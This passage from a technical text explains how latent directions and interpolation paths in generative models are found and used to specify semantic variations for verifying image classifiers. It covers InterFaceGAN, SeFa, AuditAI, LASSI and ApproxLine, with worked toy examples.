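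When r rises from 0 to 10 degrees with e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0 held fixed, the first generator rotates the 7 and changes nothing else. The second generator also turns the pair (e₁, e₂) by 90 degrees, so the stroke thins from 2.5 to 2 pixels and the crossbar grows from 6 to 7. This is the argument of Locatello and colleagues applied separately at each angle. Measuring the rotation fixes which 7s appear at 10 degrees, but not which of them is the same 7 as the one at 0 degrees.

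How the generator pairs up views from different positions matters more for some specifications than for others. It makes little difference in the taxiing proof, where the unmeasured inputs range over their whole box at every position. But a specification about one person's face at every angle up to 30 degrees depends on it. A generator trained on many faces at known angles, but never on the same face at two angles, may gradually turn one person into another as the angle changes. Training on pairs of images that show the same object before and after the change addresses this problem directly, and entanglement scores can measure how severe it is in an existing generator. Without pairs, the specification's author can let the unmeasured inputs range over a ball at every angle, which makes the set more likely to contain the right face, along with the faces of many other people.

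## Finding the direction for an attribute in a trained generator

A generator trained only on images often produces better pictures than one a specification author could train, so the author may prefer to leave it unchanged and look for a latent direction that changes the desired attribute. Some methods for finding a direction need labelled images. Others use only the generator's internal statistics or weights, and a person then has to name the resulting directions.

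### Subtracting two averages

The simplest method averages the latent vectors of images that have the attribute and subtracts the average for images that lack it. If the attribute is glasses, adding the difference to the latent vector of a face without glasses should put glasses on that face.

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses this method with Glow, a generator that can convert any photograph to a latent vector and back without loss. The labels come from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A GAN has no built-in way to convert a photograph to a latent vector, so researchers usually draw random latent vectors and label the images the GAN generates from them.

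Subtracting the average latent codes of the two groups picks up every difference between them, including unintended ones. Suppose a latent space separates two attributes perfectly, so that one unit along the first axis adds glasses and one unit along the second turns a young face into an old one. In the labelled photographs, 80% of people with glasses are old, against 30% of people without. The averages differ by 1 on the glasses axis and by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 on the age axis, so the direction is (1, 0.5). Adding it puts glasses on the face and ages it by half the step from young to old. The generator in this example has no entanglement, and the correlation comes only from the choice of photographs. Choosing groups with the same share of old people removes the age component.

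### Fitting a boundary

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, fit a classifier to the latent vectors instead. Their method, InterFaceGAN, works as follows for the face generator PGGAN.

1. Draw 500,000 random latent vectors of 512 numbers each and generate a face from each.
2. Score every face for the attribute with a separate network trained on CelebA's labels.
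3. Keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, because the scoring network is unreliable on ambiguous faces.
4. Use 70% of these to fit a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of latent vectors.
5. Take the unit vector n at right angles to the boundary, called its normal, and edit a face by replacing z with z + αn.

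Fitting a linear boundary can reduce how much age is mixed into the glasses direction. Age varies a lot within each group, so it is weak evidence about glasses, and a good fit gives it less weight. Fisher's formula divides the difference between the group averages on each axis by the variance within the groups. In the example, age alone contributes an average within-group variance of 0.185. If everything else adds 0.1 on each axis, the components become 1/0.1 = 10 and 0.5/0.285 = 1.75. The boundary's normal then points along (1, 0.18), which is closer to pure glasses than (1, 0.5), but moving along it still ages the face a little.

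Shen and colleagues found a boundary for each of pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. Each boundary classified at least 95.6% of the held-out extreme faces correctly, but only 75% to 90% of the remaining random ones. The glasses boundary scored 80.1% on the random faces, but they report that PGGAN rarely generates glasses, so a classifier that always answered "no glasses" might have scored higher.

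The method assumes that an attribute varies roughly linearly with distance from a flat boundary. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), the longer version of the work, keeps this assumption.

### Removing a second attribute

Moving along the normal for one attribute often changes another. Shen and colleagues correct for this by subtraction, and the correction follows from their linear model. In that model, the score for attribute 2 is λ₂(n₂·z), where λ₂ is a constant and n₂ is the unit normal for the attribute. A step along any vector v therefore changes the score by λ₂(n₂·v). The author wants a direction close to n₁ for which this change is zero. Trying v = n₁ − c·n₂ gives

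n₂·v = n₁·n₂ − c(n₂·n₂) = n₁·n₂ − c,

because n₂ has length 1. The change is zero when c = n₁·n₂, so the corrected direction is v = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

In the toy generator that draws a 7, the poor estimate of the rotation direction was n₁ = (0.8, 0.6), and the direction for thickness is n₂ = (0, 1). Their product n₁·n₂ is 0.8·0 + 0.6·1 = 0.6. The correction gives

v = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6·(0, 1) = (0.8, 0),

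or (1, 0) after rescaling to unit length. This is pure rotation. The author can now reach 10 degrees with a step of 1 instead of 1.25, and the stroke stays at 2 pixels.

The correction also works when the generator has learned a correlation. In the earlier generator where slanted 7s had thicker strokes, thickness was 2 + 0.4·z₁ + 0.3·z₂ pixels. The normals are (1, 0) for rotation and (0.8, 0.6) for thickness, so the corrected direction is (0.36, −0.48). Moving along it until the 7 is rotated 10 degrees leads to z = (1, −1.33), where the stroke is still 2 pixels thick. This step is 1.67 units long, compared with 1 unit along the uncorrected direction.

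However, the formula can remove only attributes for which the author has a normal. Suppose the toy generator has a third coordinate that lengthens the crossbar of the 7 by one pixel per unit, and the estimated rotation direction is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Subtracting the component along the thickness direction, now (0, 1, 0), leaves (2/3, 0, 1/3), so each 10 degrees of rotation still lengthens the crossbar by half a pixel. To remove this effect, someone would have to notice that the crossbar's length changes, label it on enough images and fit a boundary for it.

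Labels also don't help when the relationship between two attributes isn't linear. Suppose thickness is 2 + 0.5·z₂ + 0.3·z₁² pixels. Among randomly drawn 7s, those turned clockwise and those turned anticlockwise are equally thick on average, so a linear fit shows no link between rotation and thickness. The thickness normal stays at (0, 1), and the subtraction leaves the rotation direction (1, 0) unchanged. But rotating an upright 7 by 10 degrees thickens the stroke by 0.3 pixels, and rotating it by 20 degrees thickens it by 1.2 pixels.

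### How glasses come with age

Shen and colleagues found this kind of link in PGGAN. For each of three pairs of attributes, the table shows the product of the two normals and the correlation between the two attributes' scores over all 500,000 generated faces.

| Pair | Product of normals | Correlation of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
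| age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The latent coordinates are independent Gaussians, so the two columns would be equal if the linear model were exact. They are close, which supports the model as an approximation. Pose and smile were nearly independent of the other attributes, with no product above 0.10 in absolute value.

Shen and colleagues attribute the links to the training photographs, in which old men are more likely to wear glasses. The generator learned to reproduce that pattern. But the scoring network was also trained on celebrity photographs, and it may judge age partly by glasses. Such a bias would raise both columns of the table, so the agreement between the columns does not show how much of the link is in the generated faces.

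The evidence that the subtraction works is mainly example edits. An age direction that also made faces look male stopped doing so after the subtraction. This is encouraging, but selected faces can't show how often the subtraction fails.

The correction failed in one case with StyleGAN, another face generator, which converts the latent vector z into an intermediate vector w and builds the image from w. Attributes are generally better separated in the space of w vectors, called W, than in the space of z vectors, called Z. But Shen and colleagues found an age direction in W that added glasses even though it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, so the subtraction removed almost nothing. Apparently the glasses boundary did not capture one of the ways StyleGAN draws glasses. A dot product near zero is therefore weak evidence that two attributes are separate, particularly in W, where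 the coordinates need not be independent.

### Directions that people name afterwards

Other methods need no labels at first. *GANSpace* (2020) uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those already found, and so on. A standard Gaussian varies equally in every direction, so applying PCA to z would be pointless. For StyleGAN, the method instead draws many random z, converts each to w, and takes the principal components of the w vectors. BigGAN has no W space, so the method applies PCA to the activations of an intermediate layer and then searches for the latent directions that correspond to the components, according to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025).

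SeFa, introduced in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), finds directions from the generator's weights, without samples. A generator's first step typically multiplies the latent vector z by a weight matrix A and adds a constant, so moving z by αn changes the result by αAn for any z. SeFa finds the unit vectors n that make An longest, which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that this is approximately principal component analysis of the weights, while GANSpace applies principal component analysis to latent vectors.

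These methods can recover a useful axis from a mixed latent space. For the toy generator with its inputs turned by 45 degrees, and with rotation and thickness treated as the output of A, SeFa finds the directions (1, −1)/√2, which changes only rotation, and (1, 1)/√2, which changes only thickness. It succeeds because a unit step along the first direction changes A's output by a much larger number (10 degrees) than a unit step along the second (half a pixel). If the two changes were numerically equal, all directions would score the same and SeFa's choice would be arbitrary.

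The same calculation goes wrong for the generator that learned to pair slant with thick strokes. The strongest direction is almost exactly the z₁ axis, which both rotates the digit and thickens its stroke. A person looking at the resulting 7s would probably name the direction "rotation" because that is the obvious change. Although the digits do rotate, the name would be misleading in a specification, because a certificate over this direction covers almost no rotated 7s with thin strokes.

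The name a person gives a direction also depends on which images they looked at. A direction that turns the first ten faces might mostly change the hair on an eleventh. Checking the direction from many random starting points, including unusual ones, can reduce the risk of misnaming it. Methods that use the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of its local rates of change, also find directions without labels, and diffusion models need somewhat different techniques. In both cases, someone still has to work out what each direction means.

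### Controlling one layer or one channel

StyleGAN passes w to each layer of the generator separately, so an author can change w for some layers and not others. *GANSpace* uses this to control features such as hair colour and lighting.

StyleSpace allows even finer control. Each layer converts w into a list of numbers, one for each channel of the layer's feature map, that set how strongly each channel contributes. StyleSpace is the space of all these lists. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) describes a way to find single channels that control a small region of the image. It finds that edits in StyleSpace change unintended attributes significantly less than edits in W or in W+, where each layer has its own w. *StyleFusion* (2021) also describes StyleSpace as the more disentangled space.

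Such a channel makes it easy to define a latent set, because the author can specify an interval for one number and hold the rest fixed. But all the channels normally come from the same w, so raising one alone usually produces a combination that no w would give and that probably did not occur in training. The images may still look good, but the author has to check them across the whole interval.

### Separating attributes with human ratings

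Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, wanted to know which attributes cause gender classifiers to make mistakes. They needed sets of faces, which they called transects, that differed only in a chosen attribute. They avoided labelling images with a classifier because its mistakes about correlated attributes would have carried over into the directions.

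They drew 5,000 vectors from StyleGAN2 and paid people to rate each face for seven attributes and for how fake it looked. They then fit a linear model for each attribute in StyleGAN2's intermediate space. To build a transect, they moved a random point to where the boundaries of the chosen attributes meet, so that every starting face was neutral in all of them. They stepped from that point along corrected directions, each at right angles to the boundary normals of all the other attributes.

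With several attributes, subtracting the normals one at a time is not enough, because removing the second can bring back some of the first. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore convert the normals into mutually perpendicular directions before subtracting.

The correction mostly stopped shorter hair from making faces look more masculine. It made little difference to skin colour, whose normal was already nearly orthogonal to the others.

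For the main experiment they built 1,000 transects of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. People then rated all 8,000 images again. In total they collected about 520,000 ratings in about ten hours at 1.2 cents each, or roughly 6,200 dollars, which is a modest price for a specification that someone intends to rely on.

The second round of ratings revealed changes that the corrected directions had failed to prevent. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, even though the raters had scored facial hair and its normal was available for the correction. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest the beards are a likely reason the classifiers did not make more errors on long-haired men. The entangled direction may therefore have hidden a weakness in the classifiers, as the thickening stroke hid a failure in the toy example.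 After collecting the ratings, the researchers also noticed that turning dark-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, which the analysis could not account for because nobody had rated them.

Their study could tolerate such errors better than a certificate can. They treated the human ratings as the truth, even where these differed from what the generator was supposed to draw, and used a regression to adjust for attributes that had changed by accident. They also discarded images that looked fake or ambiguous, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. A verifier has to consider every point on a segment, including the faces that gained beards. An author could use the ratings to shorten the segment or reject the direction, but the ratings do not repair a proof that has already been made.

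### AuditAI and its unit tests

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses directions of this kind for verification. Its system, AuditAI, adapts unit tests from software engineering. Each test specifies one kind of variation, a range for it, and a condition the network's output must meet for every input in that range. The paper's example is a network that detects glasses, which should give the same answer at every face angle below 30 degrees.

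In practice, AuditAI verifies the classifier on latent vectors rather than generated images. The classifier and the generator share an encoder, which turns a photograph into a latent vector, and the classifier's remaining layers take that vector as input. The verifier lets the selected latent coordinates vary by up to ε, holds the others fixed, and bounds the output of these layers. This avoids the loose bounds that come from passing a set of latent vectors through an image generator. The generated images show readers what the latent range means, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

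The table lists the four datasets. The last column gives the share of test images without a proof of the correct answer when ε was half the typical value of the latent code.

| Images | Classifier's task | What varied | Not proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | recognise the object | images within a class | 51% |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | detect pneumonia, edema or fracture | X-rays with the same diagnosis | 12% to 14% |
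| FFHQ faces | detect glasses | pose; expression | 20%; 13% |
| LSUN towers | detect vegetation | clouds; brightness | 14%; 18% |

For ImageNet and the X-rays, the variation was whatever the generator produced near a given latent vector within a class, so there was no named attribute whose meaning could be checked. For the faces and towers, Bharadhwaj and colleagues used existing methods, including InterFaceGAN and SeFa, to find latent codes for pose, expression, clouds and brightness, and kept the code for glasses or vegetation fixed.

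Pose and expression were favourable choices because, at least in PGGAN, their normals were almost at right angles to the glasses normal. A unit test for age would have been harder, since ageing a face tends to add glasses, which would change the correct answer along the segment.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues checked the generator in several ways, all on X-rays. They showed people pairs of real and generated images and asked which was real. At ε up to 1.0, people did about as well as guessing, and at ε = 4.0 they were right more than 70% of the time. This test shows how far one can move before the images look fake, but a realistic X-ray may not show the intended change. They also ran an existing pneumonia detector on generated images of pneumonia patients. Its accuracy fell from 85% at ε = 0.5 to 75% at ε = 2.0, so some images at the wider range may no longer have shown pneumonia.

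They do not report measuring whether the pose direction changes only the pose, or how many degrees a given ε represents. Their results are in latent units, although the example of a unit test uses degrees. They could have tested this directly by using the shared encoder to compare photographs of the same person's face at, for example, 0 and 20 degrees. If the latent vectors differed only in the pose coordinates, and by less than ε, the certificate for the first photograph would cover the second. Running this test on real pairs of photographs would show how much of the intended set the certificate covers.

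Bharadhwaj and colleagues came close to this for brightness. They changed the brightness of real images directly and looked for certified images that a pixel-space attack could still defeat. They found 96 of 1,000 at ε = 0.5 and 85 of 1,000 at ε = 1.5, and took this as a sign that the certificates are robust. These cases could also mean that the certified latent range left out some real changes in brightness. The counts may be too high, because their tool for identifying attackable images computes bounds, which can be too loose to clear a safe image.

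### A direction that defines who is similar

LASSI, a system by Peychev and colleagues, aims to certify individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive the same treatment. If the sensitive attribute is skin tone, "all people differing only in skin tone should receive the same classification". LASSI encodes a photograph as z, takes a latent direction a for the attribute, and defines similar people as those in the images that the generative model Glow decodes from z + t·a, with t between −ε and ε.

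The certificate compares two radii. A trained network maps latent vectors to a compact representation, and a smoothing technique gives the radius of a ball that contains the representations of all the similar people. Randomised smoothing then gives a certified radius for the classifier. If the classifier's radius is larger, then with at least 98.9% confidence, everyone on the segment receives the same answer. On smile detection, the system certified 98.0% of 312 test faces for the pale-skin attribute. Training without the fairness objective certified 0.6%, with almost the same accuracy.

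The attribute vector is part of the specification, so changing it changes what the certificate means. Peychev and colleagues also computed vectors from linear boundaries and from a method that adjusts for the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the classifier's target. The table shows how many faces they could certify on the smile task for the classifier that had no fairness training.

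| Attribute | Difference of averages | Boundary normal | Correlation-adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 34.0% | 89.0% |
| Young | 38.2% | 73.1% | 95.1% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% | 71.4% | 90.8% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4% | 11.5% | 92.8% |

Some of the spread may come from the length of the segments. But for the attribute "young", the segment along the difference of averages reaches 7.8 units either side of the face and the one along the boundary normal reaches 10, and a longer segment is normally harder to certify. The direction itself therefore probably matters, although the 38.2% figure varied widely between training runs. A plausible explanation is that the difference of averages also changes how much the person smiles. The classifier would then be right to change its answer, and its failure to get a certificate would not be evidence of unfairness.

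The segment can also omit variation the specification intends. For FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, Peychev and colleagues used the label "Black" as the sensitive attribute and set ε to 0.5, so the segment extends only half the distance between the average latent vectors of the two groups. The resulting certificate covers considerably less than "the same answer whatever the person's race". The researchers warn that people outside the segment may look similar to a human observer, and that certificates may not carry over from the generator to the real world.

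They chose ε by looking at images. For a stronger test, they used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn objects whose true attributes are known, because CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin colours. They treated an object's orientation as the sensitive attribute and trained a classifier to identify the object's colour. This let them check the classifier on each of 300 test objects at all 15 real orientations.

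LASSI certified 81.3% of the objects. Its prediction changed with orientation for only one object (0.3%), which had no certificate. This is the right kind of test because it compares certificates with images that did not come from the generator, but only one object could have exposed a false certificate. LASSI also computed the attribute vectors from the full training set, before introducing a correlation between orientation and colour to bias the classifier. The two attributes varied independently in that data, which is a much easier setting than celebrity photographs, where makeup, age and hair colour tend to occur together.

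## Specifying a path between two images

LASSI and AuditAI both require someone to find and name a latent direction. A specification author who has an image from each end of the intended change can skip that step by encoding both images and verifying the classifier on the line segment between them in latent space.

In 2020, Mirman and colleagues specified a path between a face and its mirror image, using a verifier called ApproxLine. The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls the verifier GenProve and lists age, hair colour and added mustaches among the other changes a generator can make.

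The line's direction includes every difference between the two pictures. If the second 7 has a thicker stroke as well as a different angle, the digit thickens as it turns.

Even when two images differ in only one attribute, other attributes can change along the path between them. In the version of the toy generator where thickness is 2 + 0.5·z₂ + 0.3·z₁² pixels, the straight path from z = (−1, 0) to z = (1, 0) turns the 7 from 10 degrees one way to 10 degrees the other. The stroke is 2.3 pixels thick at both ends but 2 pixels thick in the middle, so an author who compared only the two end images would miss the change.

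### Why convex relaxations fail on a path

Most verifiers pass a single convex region, such as a box or a zonotope (a kind of symmetrical polytope), through the network. At the generator's output, that region contains both end pictures, so it must also contain every blend of them, including the double exposure described earlier, which is their pixel average. The verifier then has to prove that the "is bald" classifier gives the right answer on all of these blends. The specification isn't meant to cover them, but one wrong answer is enough to prevent a certificate.

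Methods that bound a probability instead of giving a yes-or-no proof have the same problem. Mirman and colleagues argue that an existing method of this kind, which takes its linear bounds from a convex relaxation, would return a correct but useless lower bound of 0 for such a path.

Splitting the line into short segments helps because the average of two nearly identical views is itself close to a real view. ApproxLine splits the line where the network bends it.

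### How ApproxLine follows the line

A ReLU unit, the most common building block in these networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Along a straight segment, the input to each unit changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. If the input is a at one end and b at the other, with opposite signs, it crosses zero a fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. ApproxLine cuts the segment at every such crossing, so each unit is either on or off throughout each piece. The layer therefore acts as a linear map on each piece and turns it into another straight piece. Repeating this for each layer gives a chain of segments that is exactly the set of possible outputs.

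The chain can become very long. For a network with L layers of up to N units, *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* gives a worst case of about (N²)^L steps to verify a segment exactly, compared with (2^N)^L for a region with more dimensions. With 100 units and 5 layers, that is 10²⁰ steps compared with roughly 10¹⁵⁰. Real networks usually stay far below the worst case, but Mirman and colleagues found that generators are harder to verify exactly than classifiers, because a good generator bends the line more.

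ApproxLine therefore gives up some precision. Before each convolutional layer, it takes chains with more than 1,000 corner points and replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with the smallest box that contains them. The setting p limits how long a segment can be, relative to the others in its chain, and still be boxed, while k limits how many segments go into one box. Proofs remain sound because each box contains the segments it replaces. The method is exact when p is 0, but if it boxes the whole line at the start, it becomes ordinary interval arithmetic, which is fast but usually fails to produce a proof.

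Each piece also has a weight, equal to the probability that a latent point drawn uniformly from the original line ends up in that piece. ApproxLine divides a segment's weight in proportion to length when it cuts the segment, and adds the weights of segments it merges into a box.

### A small example

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the procedure with images of two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The generator maps the latent line to a chain of four segments joining (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

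The classifier starts with a ReLU layer, which replaces negative values with 0. The first segment runs from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = −1, so it crosses x₁ = 0 halfway along, at (0, 2.5). The third segment also crosses x₁ = 0 halfway along, at (0, 4). Cutting at these two points and applying the ReLU gives six segments.

| Segment | From | To | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
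| 2 | (0, 2.5) | (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 3.5) | (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| 5 | (0, 4) | (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| 6 | (1, 4.5) | (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

Segments 1 to 5 are short and close together, so ApproxLine replaces them with a box of weight 0.6, in which x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 2 to 4.5. The tool then stores two corners of the box and the two ends of segment 6, which is four points instead of seven.

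The last layer computes a score for each of two classes. Mirman and colleagues use the weights 0.5 and 0.5 for class 1 and 1 and −0.25 for class 2:

class 1 = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, class 2 = x₁ − 0.25·x₂.

Over the box, the class 1 score lies between 0.5·0 + 0.5·2 = 1 and 0.5·1 + 0.5·4.5 = 2.75. The class 2 score lies between 0 − 0.25·4.5 = −1.125 and 1 − 0.25·2 = 0.5. The lowest class 1 score is higher than the highest class 2 score, so every point in the box belongs to class 1 and the box's full weight counts.

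Segment 6 ends at (3.5, 2), where class 2 scores higher than class 1, 3 to 2.75. Because the segment is not entirely in class 1, the simplest rule counts none of its weight. The classifier therefore chooses class 1 for at least 0.6 of the line.

This bound is low because the rule discards segment 6, which is mostly in class 1. Along that segment, the class 1 score stays at 2.75 while the class 2 score rises from −0.125 to 3, overtaking it 2.875/3.125 = 92% of the way along. ApproxLine tracks each segment exactly, so it can cut segment 6 at that point and count 0.92 of its weight. This raises the lower bound to 0.6 + 0.4·0.92 = 0.968, which is also the upper bound because the box leaves no weight undecided. A single box around all six segments would have given class 1 scores from 1 to 4 and class 2 scores from −1.125 to 3. These ranges overlap, so the bounds would have been 0 and 1.

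If the specification demands class 1 everywhere, the example fails it, since the last 3.2% of the line belongs to class 2.

### How much of a path keeps its attributes

Mirman and colleagues ran ApproxLine on CelebA photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They trained two types of autoencoder, a VAE and CycleAE. CycleAE is an adaptation of CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate images between two styles. The decoder had 74,128 units. The network under test had 24,676 units and predicted whether each of CelebA's 40 attributes was present.

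Their measure, attribute consistency, is the probability that the detector gives the same answer on a random image from the path as on the image decoded from the first endpoint. A consistency of 0.9 means that the answer matches on 90% of the latent line, but that part of the line may cover a different share of the physical change, such as the range of angles.

The main experiment used 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same celebrity with identical labels for all 40 attributes. Ideally, every image between the two photographs would have those labels too. The experiment compared four ways of bounding the average consistency, with a limit of 60 seconds per bound on one consumer graphics card.

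In under 30 seconds, ApproxLine computed lower and upper bounds that were less than 0.002 apart on average. The exact method often ran out of memory, and a convex method was the fastest but proved nothing. Random sampling often ran out of time, which is unsurprising because estimating a share near 90% to an interval 0.002 wide at 99.99% confidence takes about 1.4 million decoded images.

A second test, on MNIST digits, included two more precise convex methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, that needed too much memory to run on the face networks. They proved nothing on the 100 pairs tested either. The exact method succeeded on all 100 but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the MNIST networks. The layers listed in its appendix add up to about 19,000 units, but the main text gives about 98,000. If the appendix is right, the convex methods failed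 on networks a fifth the size of the face networks, which supports the argument about double exposures.

All this was possible for small images. In 2023, *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification* reported that the verifiers of the time could not handle 256 × 256-pixel face images, and the 2026 driving proofs by Akinwande and colleagues used 32 × 32-pixel images.

### A turning head and a mustache

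For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues used one photograph to compare four autoencoders, a VAE and a CycleAE with 32 latent dimensions and the same pair with 64, each trained for 20 epochs. A real head keeps all 40 attributes as it turns, since none of them describes pose. Even in the worst case, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 stayed the same along the whole path. The CycleAE with 64 dimensions did best. ApproxLine took under 50 seconds for each model. Its upper and lower bounds never differed by more than 0.000003, so the remaining attributes failed because the detector's answer changed somewhere on the path, not because the bounds were loose.

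The models were also ranked by consistency averaged over the attributes, which can hide a serious failure. If 39 attributes are consistent along the whole path and one is consistent on only 20% of it, the average is still 98%, so someone certifying a baldness classifier needs the consistency for baldness itself.

In the mustache test, Mirman and colleagues computed a mustache vector from CelebA's 80,000 training images by the difference-of-averages method. They made the second end of the path by adding twice that vector to the code of one face, instead of using a second photograph. They proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", held along the whole path. The mustache is among the other ten and ought to change, but the remaining nine possibly should not have changed.

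One of the nine was "no beard", which held for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. If the answer changed only once, it changed after about 1.67 of the 2 mustache vectors. It is hard to say whether this was a fault, because a face with a very heavy mustache may no longer deserve the label "no beard". In that case, the specification was wrong to require the label to stay the same.

### Three objections to interpolated paths

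*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification* (Yuan, Wang and Su) raises three objections to using such paths as specifications. Mirman and colleagues' results are relevant to two of them.

The first objection is that a suitable second picture may not exist. For a dog lying down, whoever writes the specification would need photographs of the same dog standing and lying down. Mirman and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways, and both have drawbacks.

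Mirroring works only for changes that a mirror image produces, and the photograph fixes their range. A head photographed at 20 degrees to the left gives a path from 20 degrees left to 20 degrees right, so if the intended set is this face at every angle up to 30 degrees, the path omits the angles beyond 20. A photograph taken from the front gives almost no turn. Mirroring also flips anything asymmetrical, so light from the left becomes light from the right and a side parting moves across the head. Halfway along the path, the decoder might draw a centre parting that the person never had.

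An attribute vector can produce the second image for any labelled attribute, but it is again difficult to find a direction that changes only that attribute, and whoever writes the specification still has to decide how far to move along it to add, say, a mustache. Sometimes a real second photograph is available, as when a fixed traffic camera records the same junction dry and wet. But the cars will be different, so the path would have to turn some cars into others as the rain started.

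The second objection is that the path may change something other than the intended attribute. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a path between two orientations of a face along which the gender changes. They present this as a possibility and give no rate for it, but the turning-head result confirms that such changes happen. In the worst case, the detector's answer changed for eight attributes unrelated to pose. This was for one photograph, so the number might be higher or lower for other faces.

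However, the same result also shows how to deal with the problem. CelebA has a label for gender, so ApproxLine can either prove that the detector's answer on gender never changes along a given path or find that it does. An author could then certify only the paths that pass. Some attributes pass more easily than others because many of the 40 are rare. For example, a decoded face would have to change a great deal before the detector reported baldness. Some of the 32 successes may therefore be weak evidence that the path was clean.

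The third objection is that the path may go through variations out of order or beyond the intended range. A path from a picture to the same picture rotated by 30 degrees might pass through a rotation of 90 degrees. The images rotated beyond 30 degrees would be excess, and if the path jumped from 10 degrees to 90 and back to 30, it would also omit most of the rotations the specification's author wanted.

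Mirman and colleagues' measurements cannot show whether the head turns smoothly along the path, because no CelebA attribute measures pose. Their proof that 32 attributes stayed the same is equally compatible with a head that turns too far and comes back, or one that hardly turns.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether images decoded between two endpoints stay within the range of variation between them, using a generator they had retrained to keep images within that range. They took 100 pairs of images that differed by a known shift, rotation, scaling or shear, such as a 30-degree rotation. They decoded random points on the line between each pair and measured the object in each image by its smallest enclosing rectangle. The object stayed within the known difference in all 10,000 checks.

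This is good evidence that a path can follow the intended change, at least for changes that have a formula, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary generator's paths fail to do so. With only 100 pairs, a failure rate of up to about 3% could also have gone undetected. The check would also miss a reversal, such as a rotation that rises to 25 degrees, falls to 5 and then rises to 30.

ApproxLine could check the range directly because it accepts any output condition made of linear constraints. An author could replace the attribute detector with a network that estimates the head's angle and require the estimate to stay between 0 and 30 degrees along the whole path. If the head swung out to 90 degrees, the proof should fail. The head could still turn back partway while staying within that range. To check for such reversals, the author could cut the path into about 30 parts and require each part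 to stay within a degree or two of its expected angle, if the generator turns the head at a fairly even rate.

### What an attribute detector can check

All these checks assume that the detector or the angle estimator is right, and both are trained networks. Mirman and colleagues recognise this and describe how to read their results. The result tests the generator if the detector is trusted, or the detector if the generator is trusted. If neither is trustworthy, the result shows only whether the two agree.

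In the baldness example, the "is bald" classifier is one of the detector's 40 outputs, and the other 39 are used to check the path. All 40 come from the same layers, so a decoded face that causes an error in one output may well cause errors in the others too.

Consistent predictions can also be wrong. In the main experiment, consistency compares the detector's predictions along the path with its prediction at the first end. If the detector wrongly predicts baldness there and at every later point, its consistency is a perfect 1. Similarly, if the detector had learned from the CelebA photographs to infer gender mostly from hair length, it would predict "female" along a whole path that gradually changed the shape of a woman's face into a man's but kept her hair long.

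The 40 attributes do not include identity. A path can therefore change one person into another while all 40 attributes, including hair and age, stay the same. A specification meant to cover "this face at every angle" would then include someone else's face. A face-recognition network could help detect this, but it would make its own errors, and many such networks are less reliable when the head turns.

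The path also starts at the decoder's reconstruction of the photograph, not at the photograph itself. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, verify latent sets another way, by adding an invertible encoder to the network under test.

Human raters can provide a check that does not share the detector's training. They can judge 50 evenly spaced images from a path for pose, identity and each of the 40 attributes. At the 1.2 cents a rating that Balakrishnan and colleagues paid, five raters answering 42 questions about each image would cost about 126 dollars. If the detector agrees with the raters on those images, a proof that its answer never changes between them is much better evidence that the picture doesn't change either. For a certificate over hundreds of photographs, an author would probably have to limit the ratings to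 a sample of the paths and accept some risk on the rest.

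## Setting the size of the set when latent distance is uneven

Whether a latent set follows a labelled direction or joins two photographs, its author has to decide where it ends. The verifier needs the limits in latent units, but the author usually thinks in degrees or some other physical unit. In the toy generator the conversion was easy because every latent unit turned the 7 by 10 degrees. Real generators may change an image quickly in one part of the latent space and slowly in another.

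Suppose instead that moving a single coordinate z from 0 to 1 rotates the 7 by 10z + 5z³ degrees. The rotation is then 5.6 degrees at z = 0.5 and 15 degrees at z = 1. An author who wants rotations up to 7.5 degrees, and takes the first half of the segment because 7.5 is half of 15, will omit every rotation between 5.6 and 7.5 degrees.

### One classifier with three pass rates

Suppose a classifier reads this 7 correctly up to 10 degrees and fails at every larger angle. The rotation reaches 10 degrees at z = 0.77, and ApproxLine weights each piece of the segment by its latent length. A verifier that does this will report that the classifier passes on 77% of the set, although it passes on only 67% of the 15-degree range.

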